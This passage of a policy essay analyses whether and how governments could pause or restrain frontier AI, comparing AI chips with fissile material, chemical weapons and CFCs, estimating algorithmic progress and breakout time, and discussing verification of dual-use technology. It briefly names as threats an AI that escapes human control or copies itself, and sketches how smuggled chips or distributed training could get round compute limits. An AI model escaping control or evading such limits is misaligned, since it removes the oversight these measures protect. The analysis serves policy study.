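Competition weakens the argument even more. Suppose a rival is certain to build the same AI with the same chance of disaster, p. A company that stays out then expects (1 − p)S instead of a certain S, while one that joins in expects (1 − p)(S + G). Joining in is better for any positive G, so even a company that puts p at 90 percent has reason to build the AI.

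Anthropic seems to reason somewhat like this. Its prospectus mentions "existential risks to society", but as Mowshowitz reads it, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks he puts business first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf may be right, but someone who believed that other companies would build the technology anyway could go public however worried he was, so the share sale is weak evidence of how dangerous Amodei thinks AI is.

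If rivals would keep an agreement to hold back, the original comparison would apply again, because holding back would then preserve S. Grace's argument is therefore more useful as a reason for several builders to stop together than for any one of them to stop alone.

### When a delay pays for itself

Many proposals would delay advanced AI rather than give it up for good, and it is possible to work out roughly when a delay is worth its cost. Call the total value at stake 1. Building now carries a probability p of losing all of it, so the expected value is 1 − p. A delay costs a share c of the value and lowers the probability of losing everything to q, which gives (1 − c)(1 − q). The delay pays if

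(1 − c)(1 − q) > 1 − p, or equivalently q < (p − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a delay would lose 1 percent of the value. The right-hand side is then 0.09 / 0.99, so the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 9.1 percent. Safety researchers would have to use the extra time to remove a bit less than a tenth of the risk.

| Risk if built now | Risk must fall below this if the delay costs 1% | Risk must fall below this if the delay costs 5% |
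|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | The delay never pays |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% |

Somebody who thinks the risk is 2 percent should be quite reluctant to accept a delay, since the delay would have to halve that risk to justify a loss of 1 percent. If they think the risk is 50 percent, almost any reduction would justify the same loss. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI may come from different estimates of the risk.

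How much value a delay would lose is also open to dispute. If AI's benefits would flow evenly for a century, a one-year delay loses 1 percent of them. But people often value a benefit less the later it comes. Somebody who discounts the future at 5 percent a year loses about 4.8 percent of the value by waiting a year, and would need the risk to fall from 10 percent to below 5.5 percent to justify the delay. An investor who wants a return of 12 percent a year would reject the delay even if it removed the risk completely. However, the total at stake includes everything people already have, which they can go on enjoying during the delay, and this makes c, the share of value lost by waiting, smaller.

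None of this shows that a delay would reduce the risk. It might have no effect if safety researchers need the next generation of models to make progress, and it might increase the risk if a less careful developer used the time to take the lead.

Even a company that agrees with everyone else about the danger has more reason to avoid a delay, because society would get the same technology a year later, while a company that waits alone may lose its customers. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. If its sales had stayed flat, it would have collected about $5 billion less in the third quarter, nearly a third of that quarter's total. A pause in training would not stop sales growth that abruptly. But if the risk is 10 percent, a delay that costs a company more than 10 percent of its value cannot be worthwhile for the company, even if it removes the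 risk entirely. The delay would also probably not make the world much safer, because the company's rivals would still be building.

Companies also don't bear all the harm from every disaster. Human extinction would kill the shareholders too, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease might do enormous harm to other people and leave the developer in business. Suppose a disaster would destroy all of AI's value to society but only a tenth of its value to the company. With a 10 percent risk, the company's expected loss is 1 percent of that value. A delay that reduced AI's value by 1 percent for both would leave the company no better off even if it eliminated the risk, while society would benefit if the delay cut the risk below 9.1 percent. Making companies liable for the harm they cause would narrow this gap, at least for disasters that leave people able to sue.

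Anthropic has more legal freedom than most companies to accept such a cost. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so outside investors can't easily dictate what Anthropic does. Even so, Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

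## Controlling inputs: nuclear material, chemicals, AI chips and algorithms

A government that can withhold something every developer needs doesn't have to persuade each company to hold back. Such an input is called a chokepoint if it is necessary, scarce and available from only a few suppliers. Enriched uranium is the standard example. For now, AI has an equivalent in the most advanced chips, which fewer companies can make than countries can enrich uranium. Pessimists who say AI has no equivalent, because people can copy algorithms and weights, overlook the chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires, and chip controls do very little about a model whose weights are already public.

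### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, which usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactors but must be separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel in a special plant. Even a good bomb design is useless without one of these materials. Enrichment and separation plants take years to build, so the material remained a chokepoint long after the basic physics was in textbooks.

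The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that they aren't the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money, so its choice of 8 kg is partly a budget decision.

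Inspectors audit a plant's books by adding what came in to the opening stock, subtracting what went out, and comparing the result with what is there now. Some material is nearly always unaccounted for, because nobody can measure it perfectly. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and samples, and look out for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection.

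How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly stolen or diverted material could be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a country with its facilities ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7–10 days. Pure compounds of either would take 1–3 weeks, and low-enriched uranium 3–12 months. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In 2024, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

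Very little weapons material seems to have leaked through theft. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which radioactive material was outside official control, 359 of them likely linked to trafficking or malicious use. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an earlier count of 290 cases with such a link, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Both counts include only incidents that governments noticed and reported.

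Know-how leaked much more. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers from his Dutch employers to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. Export controls would have caught a complete centrifuge, so the network traded steel parts, magnets and electrical gear separately, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). The Institute for Science and International Security points out that Iran and Libya nearly acquired full-scale enrichment plants this way while under IAEA safeguards. Arresting the suppliers did not recover the designs. But the buyers needed years to turn designs into enriched uranium, and Libya gave up before producing any.

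A government can also shut inspectors out. Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The stockpile held enough uranium-235 for about ten significant quantities, and the agency had verified all but 8 kg of it, so the accounting worked well while inspectors had access. The agency's check of the stockpile was overdue by the end of July 2025, and a year after the attacks it still couldn't say how much of the material existed or where it was (IAEA, 2026). As of November 2026, it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

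### Weapons chemicals and ozone-depleting gases

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, partly by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and some of their immediate ingredients, which have almost no civilian use. A country may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use in large volumes to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, and inspectors visit some of them.

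Only the chemicals in Schedule 1 come close to being a chokepoint, and the lists have large gaps. Chlorine is on none of them because cities need it to treat water, yet Syrian forces dropped it from helicopters. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belongs to a family of chemicals that members added to the lists only afterwards. The treaty partly makes up for these gaps by banning any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, listed or not.

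Despite these leaks, by July 2023 members had destroyed the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. This shows that restraint can succeed without tight control of inputs, but it is limited as a guide to advanced AI. Armies with masks and protective suits can fight through a chemical attack, so most governments were giving up a weapon of modest military value, and few people expect advanced AI to be so easy to do without.

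The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a much better chokepoint. Refrigerators, spray cans and foams around the world used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, but only a small number of chemical companies made them, and one of these, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Governments could therefore restrict production at a few large plants instead of policing every refrigerator. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries more time to comply, and later paid for their switch to substitutes.

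Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs. DuPont and its rivals could sell replacement gases, often at higher prices, and their customers could still refrigerate food. An AI company that gave up its next frontier model would have no comparable substitute to sell, though it could perhaps sell narrower AI products that earn less.

People evaded CFC controls wherever the old gas was cheaper. Smugglers brought large amounts into the United States in the 1990s for people who didn't want to replace their car air conditioners. After 2012, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could detect the gas even if producers hid their factories, but training an AI model in secret releases nothing comparable into the air for them to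 measure.

### From lithography machines to data centers

Making an AI chip requires several things that very few companies can supply.

1. Lithography: a machine prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, which it produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. One Dutch company, ASML, sells these machines, at roughly $200 million or more each.
2. Fabrication: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, by a common estimate from the mid-2020s. Samsung and Intel are its main rivals. Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no factories that make them.
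3. High-bandwidth memory: stacks of memory sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.
4. Data centers: operators install the finished chips by the thousand, with fast links between them so that they can work on a single model. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, and that most of the chips are in the United States.

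A country that loses access at any of the first three steps can't easily replace it. Chinese factories have made fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, but with more steps and more waste. By the end of 2025, China also reportedly had a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also expects new chips to be considerably easier for governments to track than ones already sold.

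The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling has been substantial. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026, prosecutors charged the co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, a case Barnett cites. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $2.5 billion would buy around 80,000 of them, or fewer if that figure included servers. That could be enough for a frontier training run, though chips scattered among many buyers are much less useful for training than chips in one building.

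Governments have also loosened the controls. In May 2026 the United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. A chokepoint lets governments restrict a technology, but they may prefer the large sums of money that sales bring in.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Several of the works that Hatz reviewed rely on a comparison between chips and fissile material. The comparison is strongest on scarcity.

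| | Fissile material for weapons | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, and a bomb needs kilograms | A few companies make the chips, and a frontier model needs thousands |
| Detectability | Radioactive, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can sample | No telltale emissions, but large clusters need a lot of power and cooling |
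| Civilian demand | Small, mainly research reactors and some recycled fuel | Enormous, across much of the economy |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |

The biggest practical difference between controlling highly enriched uranium and controlling AI chips is civilian demand. Banning nearly all trade in highly enriched uranium would inconvenience only a few reactor operators, while a comparable ban on AI chips would shut down products that hundreds of millions of people use. Governments would therefore have to let most chips run and check what they were used for, which is harder than counting them.

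Large clusters are currently easy to spot. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. But if efficiency triples every year, about 400 chips could do the same job after five years. They would draw only 280 kilowatts, and an ordinary commercial building could hide them.

Smuggled chips break or become obsolete, while stolen plutonium stays dangerous for millennia. That difference would help enforce a treaty only if algorithmic progress also slowed a great deal, because a chip that is obsolete compared with newer ones may still be able to train a forbidden model. Suppose a tenth of a hidden stockpile fails each year while training methods triple in efficiency. After three years, 73 percent of the chips still work and each can do what 27 could at the start, so the stockpile can do about 20 times as much as it could originally.

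### What happens when governments try to control information

In the 1990s, the United States tried to control strong encryption software, which can be copied, by classing it as a munition. Companies that wanted to sell abroad generally had to limit their products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that a graduate student cracked one in under four hours in 1997.

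Determined users got strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later printed version and rebuilt the software. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in 2000.

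Even so, the controls changed what most people used. For much of the decade, foreign customers of American software companies got weak encryption by default, because the companies obeyed the law and the customers didn't look for something better. This suggests that rules on copyable technology can hold back large companies and their ordinary customers, but not people determined to get it. Similarly, a ban might keep a dangerous AI model out of popular products but not stop a hostile state from getting it.

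Encryption was also unusually hard to control. The programs were small, ran on any personal computer, and relied on mathematics that foreign experts already knew. Frontier model weights are very expensive to produce, and only one company has them until somebody leaks or publishes them. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling weights before release than they had with encryption, and about the same chance afterwards.

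Weapons programs provide a more hopeful precedent, because much of what their staff know is tacit, learned by practice and never fully written down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons relies so heavily on this knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" them if the designers retired without training successors. When the United States tried in the 2000s to resume making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, it had few records and most of the experts had left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recovering the process, partly because an impurity that nobody had known about turned out to be essential.

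Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money, several trained scientists and the right literature. It still failed when it tried to make biological weapons, at one point spraying Tokyo with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge. Barnett says that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anybody noticing. The analogy with nuclear weapons no longer holds once training ends, because somebody still has to build a bomb from its design, whereas a file of weights is the finished product and running it takes hardly any of the skill that went into making it. If AI systems learn to do AI research, people would be able to copy the researchers' skill as well, and restrictions on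 human researchers would matter far less.

### How quickly better algorithms erode a limit on chips

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods divide that requirement by r each year. The requirement falls to 10²⁴, a hundredth as much, after log(100) / log(r) years.

| Improvement per year | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Operations needed after two years |
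|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10²² |

A government that banned training at or above 10²⁴ operations, as MIRI's draft treaty would, could therefore block this capability for over four years at the threefold rate, but for little more than one year at the sixtyfold rate.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the necessary pretraining compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, apparently the same one, so it doesn't add independent support.

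The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and fits a line through those models. Repeating this for many scores gives rates with a median of 16× a year and a subjectively weighted average of 57×.

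The rates for individual scores range from about 2× to almost 30,000×. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and also suspected that two unusually inefficient models accounted for the results. Removing them lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, so that suspicion was mostly wrong, but the complaint about the spread is fair. Overall, MIRI expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

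Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, and explains why nobody can be much more precise. Companies often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers may tune their models to them. Many trend lines rest on only a handful of models. Statistical analyses that use all the data at once need assumptions, such as that every lab's methods are equally good at a given moment, and relaxing that one might cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is also imprecise, estimating a gain of 4× a year for one family of models with a confidence interval from 1× to 10×.

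Estimates of progress also differ in what they count. Some cover only pretraining and leave out the reinforcement learning that produced recent reasoning models. Others include distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train, not counting the compute already used to train the larger model.

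The sixtyfold figure measures how fast the cost of an existing capability falls once somebody has shown that it is possible and others can learn from the model that has it. It is therefore useful for estimating how soon smaller groups could reproduce today's frontier models. If a treaty stopped everyone from reaching the next level of capability, there would be no model at that level to distill, and the cost of reaching it would probably fall more slowly. A limit set before a capability exists should therefore last longer than the same limit set afterwards.

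Slower growth in compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that most gave small gains, adding up to less than a factor of ten. Two changes accounted for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both bring larger gains when a developer uses more compute. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

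If most algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, much of the apparent gain from new ideas comes from larger training runs, and developers with small clusters benefit less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. In that model, capabilities eventually stall once compute stops growing, even if AI systems do the research. But the paper also suggests that researchers under a lasting compute limit might concentrate on making small runs more effective, as academic labs already do.

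The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate from that by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks are responsible for a large part of recent progress. Capabilities kept improving in the year before Epoch AI's analysis without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if scale is the main cause. A government planning a compute limit would be unwise to count on more than a few years before having to tighten it.

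### Open weights and training across many sites

By late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the best closed ones. People could keep using any released model during a halt, because governments can't recall the copies. Each release also gives developers a better model to learn from. If the gap stays at a few months, governments can contain a dangerous capability for only about that long after it first appears, unless they can stop the release of downloadable models that have it.

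Keeping the weights secret isn't simple either. Training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett points out that the developer is better placed than any outsider to smuggle a copy out. Uranium is easier to control because a country can't use the same kilogram in two bombs, whereas one file of weights can run on any number of machines at once.

This is worse because training a model takes many chips but running it takes only a few. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small to monitor. If that model could do AI research, its owner could keep improving algorithms without any large training runs.

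Distributed training could also help people get around the limits on training. Normally the chips exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast links and have to sit close together. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for many steps, sometimes hundreds, before merging the results over a slower connection. Google DeepMind researchers published further improvements in 2026. In March of that year, another group described Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another.

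A rough calculation illustrates the threat. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a 16-chip cluster performs about 2 × 10²³ in a year. Ignoring any loss from slow connections, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 500 such clusters a year, with chips costing around $250 million. Organizing that in secret would be very difficult for anyone but a state. Once algorithmic progress cuts the requirement to 10²⁴ operations, five clusters with $2.5 million of chips would be enough, and a wealthy private group could manage it.

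Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that distributed training produces. Barnett cautions that competent adversaries might be able to defeat the traffic checks, and a lower size limit would mean inspecting many more owners.

### Which losses governments could reverse

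Barnett's paper lists 15 developments that could cost governments the option of restraining AI, and rates how easily they could undo each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states won't punish violators |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread out of sight; chip production spreads; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics turns less favorable |
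| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less compute or gain more from running longer; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; an AI that can survive and copy itself gets loose |

The ratings are one researcher's judgments, most of them only briefly argued, but they follow a sensible pattern. Everything in the bottom row involves information that people or AI systems can copy. Governments could in principle buy back or seize chips, and politicians can change their minds, though possibly not in time. The developments also reinforce one another. For example, chips in hidden locations make distributed training more dangerous, and failing to limit research speeds up the algorithmic progress that makes small clusters sufficient.

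Barnett concludes that governments should preserve the option of a halt now, even if they don't yet want one. They should track existing chips, require that new ones run only after their location is verified, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They should also steer small customers toward renting chips in large data centers instead of buying them. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first too dangerous to copy, so a government that waits for a clear warning may get it too late.

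Barnett describes the costs of these measures as relatively small, which seems optimistic. Chip makers would lose sales, and whoever controls a location check that can switch off a chip would have power over the chip's owner. Countries that rented their computing power from abroad would have to trust foreign companies and governments not to cut them off. Some would respond by building their own chip industries, which would weaken the chokepoint the measures are meant to protect.

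## Dual use and checking that rivals comply

A government can count a rival's chips without knowing what the rival uses them for. Every dual-use technology raises this difficulty, because its harmless and dangerous uses are hard to separate. Past treaties got around it when inspectors could look closely without learning much else of value. Such inspection would be hard under a treaty that limits what people may use AI for, and somewhat easier under one that limits large training runs whatever their purpose. This is an advantage of a general halt over some narrower forms of restraint.

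### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to control

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but states have still agreed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of the technology to explain why states agree to limit some weapons and not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. A battleship has armor and huge guns that no cargo ship carries, but a plant that grows germs for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart.

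Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. An inspector in a drone factory might learn the weaknesses of many other drones, along with valuable trade secrets, while an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Countries therefore have more reason to keep inspectors away from a technology they use widely.

States can usually cope with one of these problems. When both are present, they need intrusive inspections but can't tolerate them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and they tested the idea on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Of the five that fell into the dead zone, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and it had no means of verification.

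Vaynman and Volpe assigned the technologies' scores themselves, and other causes could explain many of the outcomes. Their comparison of missiles with satellites is more convincing because it covers the same two rivals in the same years. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

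Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and shipping companies depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a ban without inspections, and that inspections might reveal too much. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987, so hostility between them can't fully explain the failure.

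### Where AI falls

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Poorly, until a late stage | Narrowly | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Poorly | Narrowly by armies, widely by industry | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Poorly | Narrowly by armies, widely by industry | Treaty without verification |
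| AI | Poorly | Widely by both | No treaty limiting it |

Nuclear technology belongs in the first row because a plant that enriches reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for bombs, but few other industries need such a plant. Chemical and biological technology have identical scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biology in the dead zone. So the scores alone can't explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one doesn't. Quantity probably matters too, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a few vials of bacteria can grow into a weapon within weeks. A state can therefore destroy its biological stock before inspectors arrive and start again later.

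Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or bombing raids, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which it was doing might learn about every other system built on it. This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI, but a weaker one against a limit on training, because a ban on all runs above some size would apply to hospitals as well as armies. Inspectors would only have to tell forbidden computing from permitted computing. That is still difficult, since a training run can look like other work in a data center, but they might manage it by measuring how the chips are used, without reading the model's weights.

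A limit on capability requires more disclosure, because somebody has to test the model. A ban on one military use requires even more, because someone could use almost any copy of a general model to break it. So a narrower restriction may be easier to accept politically but harder to check.

When a technology can't be monitored, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behavior, by watching for harmful actions rather than possession. Other countries can then respond only after the damage, which might be tolerable for a cyberattack that shuts down a port but hardly for an AI that escapes human control.

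### How three treaties handled dual use

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with dual use by trading access for inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and opened their civilian nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, including enrichment, and the nuclear powers promised to share it and to negotiate toward disarmament.

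Inspections also helped the inspected countries prove that they were complying. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which made a Soviet attack less likely. An AI version of this bargain might give countries that forgo frontier training access to the best existing models. A supplier can cut off access to a model running on its own computers much more easily than it can take back a reactor, so it would keep some power to enforce the deal.

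The nuclear bargain also gave cheaters a head start. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared facilities. Some were on a site that inspectors visited regularly, but the inspectors checked only the material Iraq declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

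The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose and requires the type and quantity that somebody holds to fit the permitted purpose they claim. Inspectors can therefore ask why a pesticide company has ten times as much of an ingredient as it could sell, even though they can't see its intentions. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, so a host may cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go. Members can also demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

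This system still missed some cheating. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, yet the treaty's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in March 2017. A rule based on purpose would be even weaker for AI, because one copy of a model is enough for any purpose, so inspectors couldn't use quantity as a clue.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule about purpose but no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then expanded its germ-weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization.

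In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to go and look. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and found equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

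Members spent the rest of the 1990s drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose American biodefense work and companies' secrets. These are the two problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Without verification, the treaty may still have restrained countries that had little wish to cheat, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from running the largest germ-weapons program in history for nearly two decades.

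### Breakout time and the Iran agreement

Even good inspectors may find cheating too late. Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts to cheat. An agreement is safe only if the other parties can detect cheating and respond in less than the breakout time.

Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran, the United States and five other powers around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would take longer, but a small team could do that in an ordinary building, so the negotiators focused on uranium production, which they could monitor. By American estimates, the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

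We can roughly check the one-year figure. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and making one significant quantity of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its basic centrifuges, each of which did a little under one unit a year, so they would have needed about 14 months. Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, and starting with this gas would have cut the time to about a year. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes more than half the work needed to reach 90 percent, so limiting the centrifuges without limiting the stockpile would have achieved much less.

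Inspectors watched the declared plants continuously, and Iran could delay access to a suspicious undeclared site for about 24 days at most. That left most of a year for sanctions, diplomacy or an attack. But the limits were temporary. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink to almost zero after about 13 years, once Iran could install better centrifuges.

The agreement ended much sooner for political reasons. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021. By early 2023 a Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran. Another war followed in 2026, and by July the American and Iranian governments had pledged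 to restart nuclear talks while fighting continued.

The agreement shows that rivals can negotiate a specific amount of warning time and verify it, but also that the warning is of little use if a party leaves openly. Nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of 25 kg of uranium-235, and better algorithms would shorten breakout time even if nobody bought another chip.

### How an AI pause could run out of warning time

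*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause between two countries. In the model, the leader is six months ahead. At full speed, it would need 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model also assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months, including during the pause.

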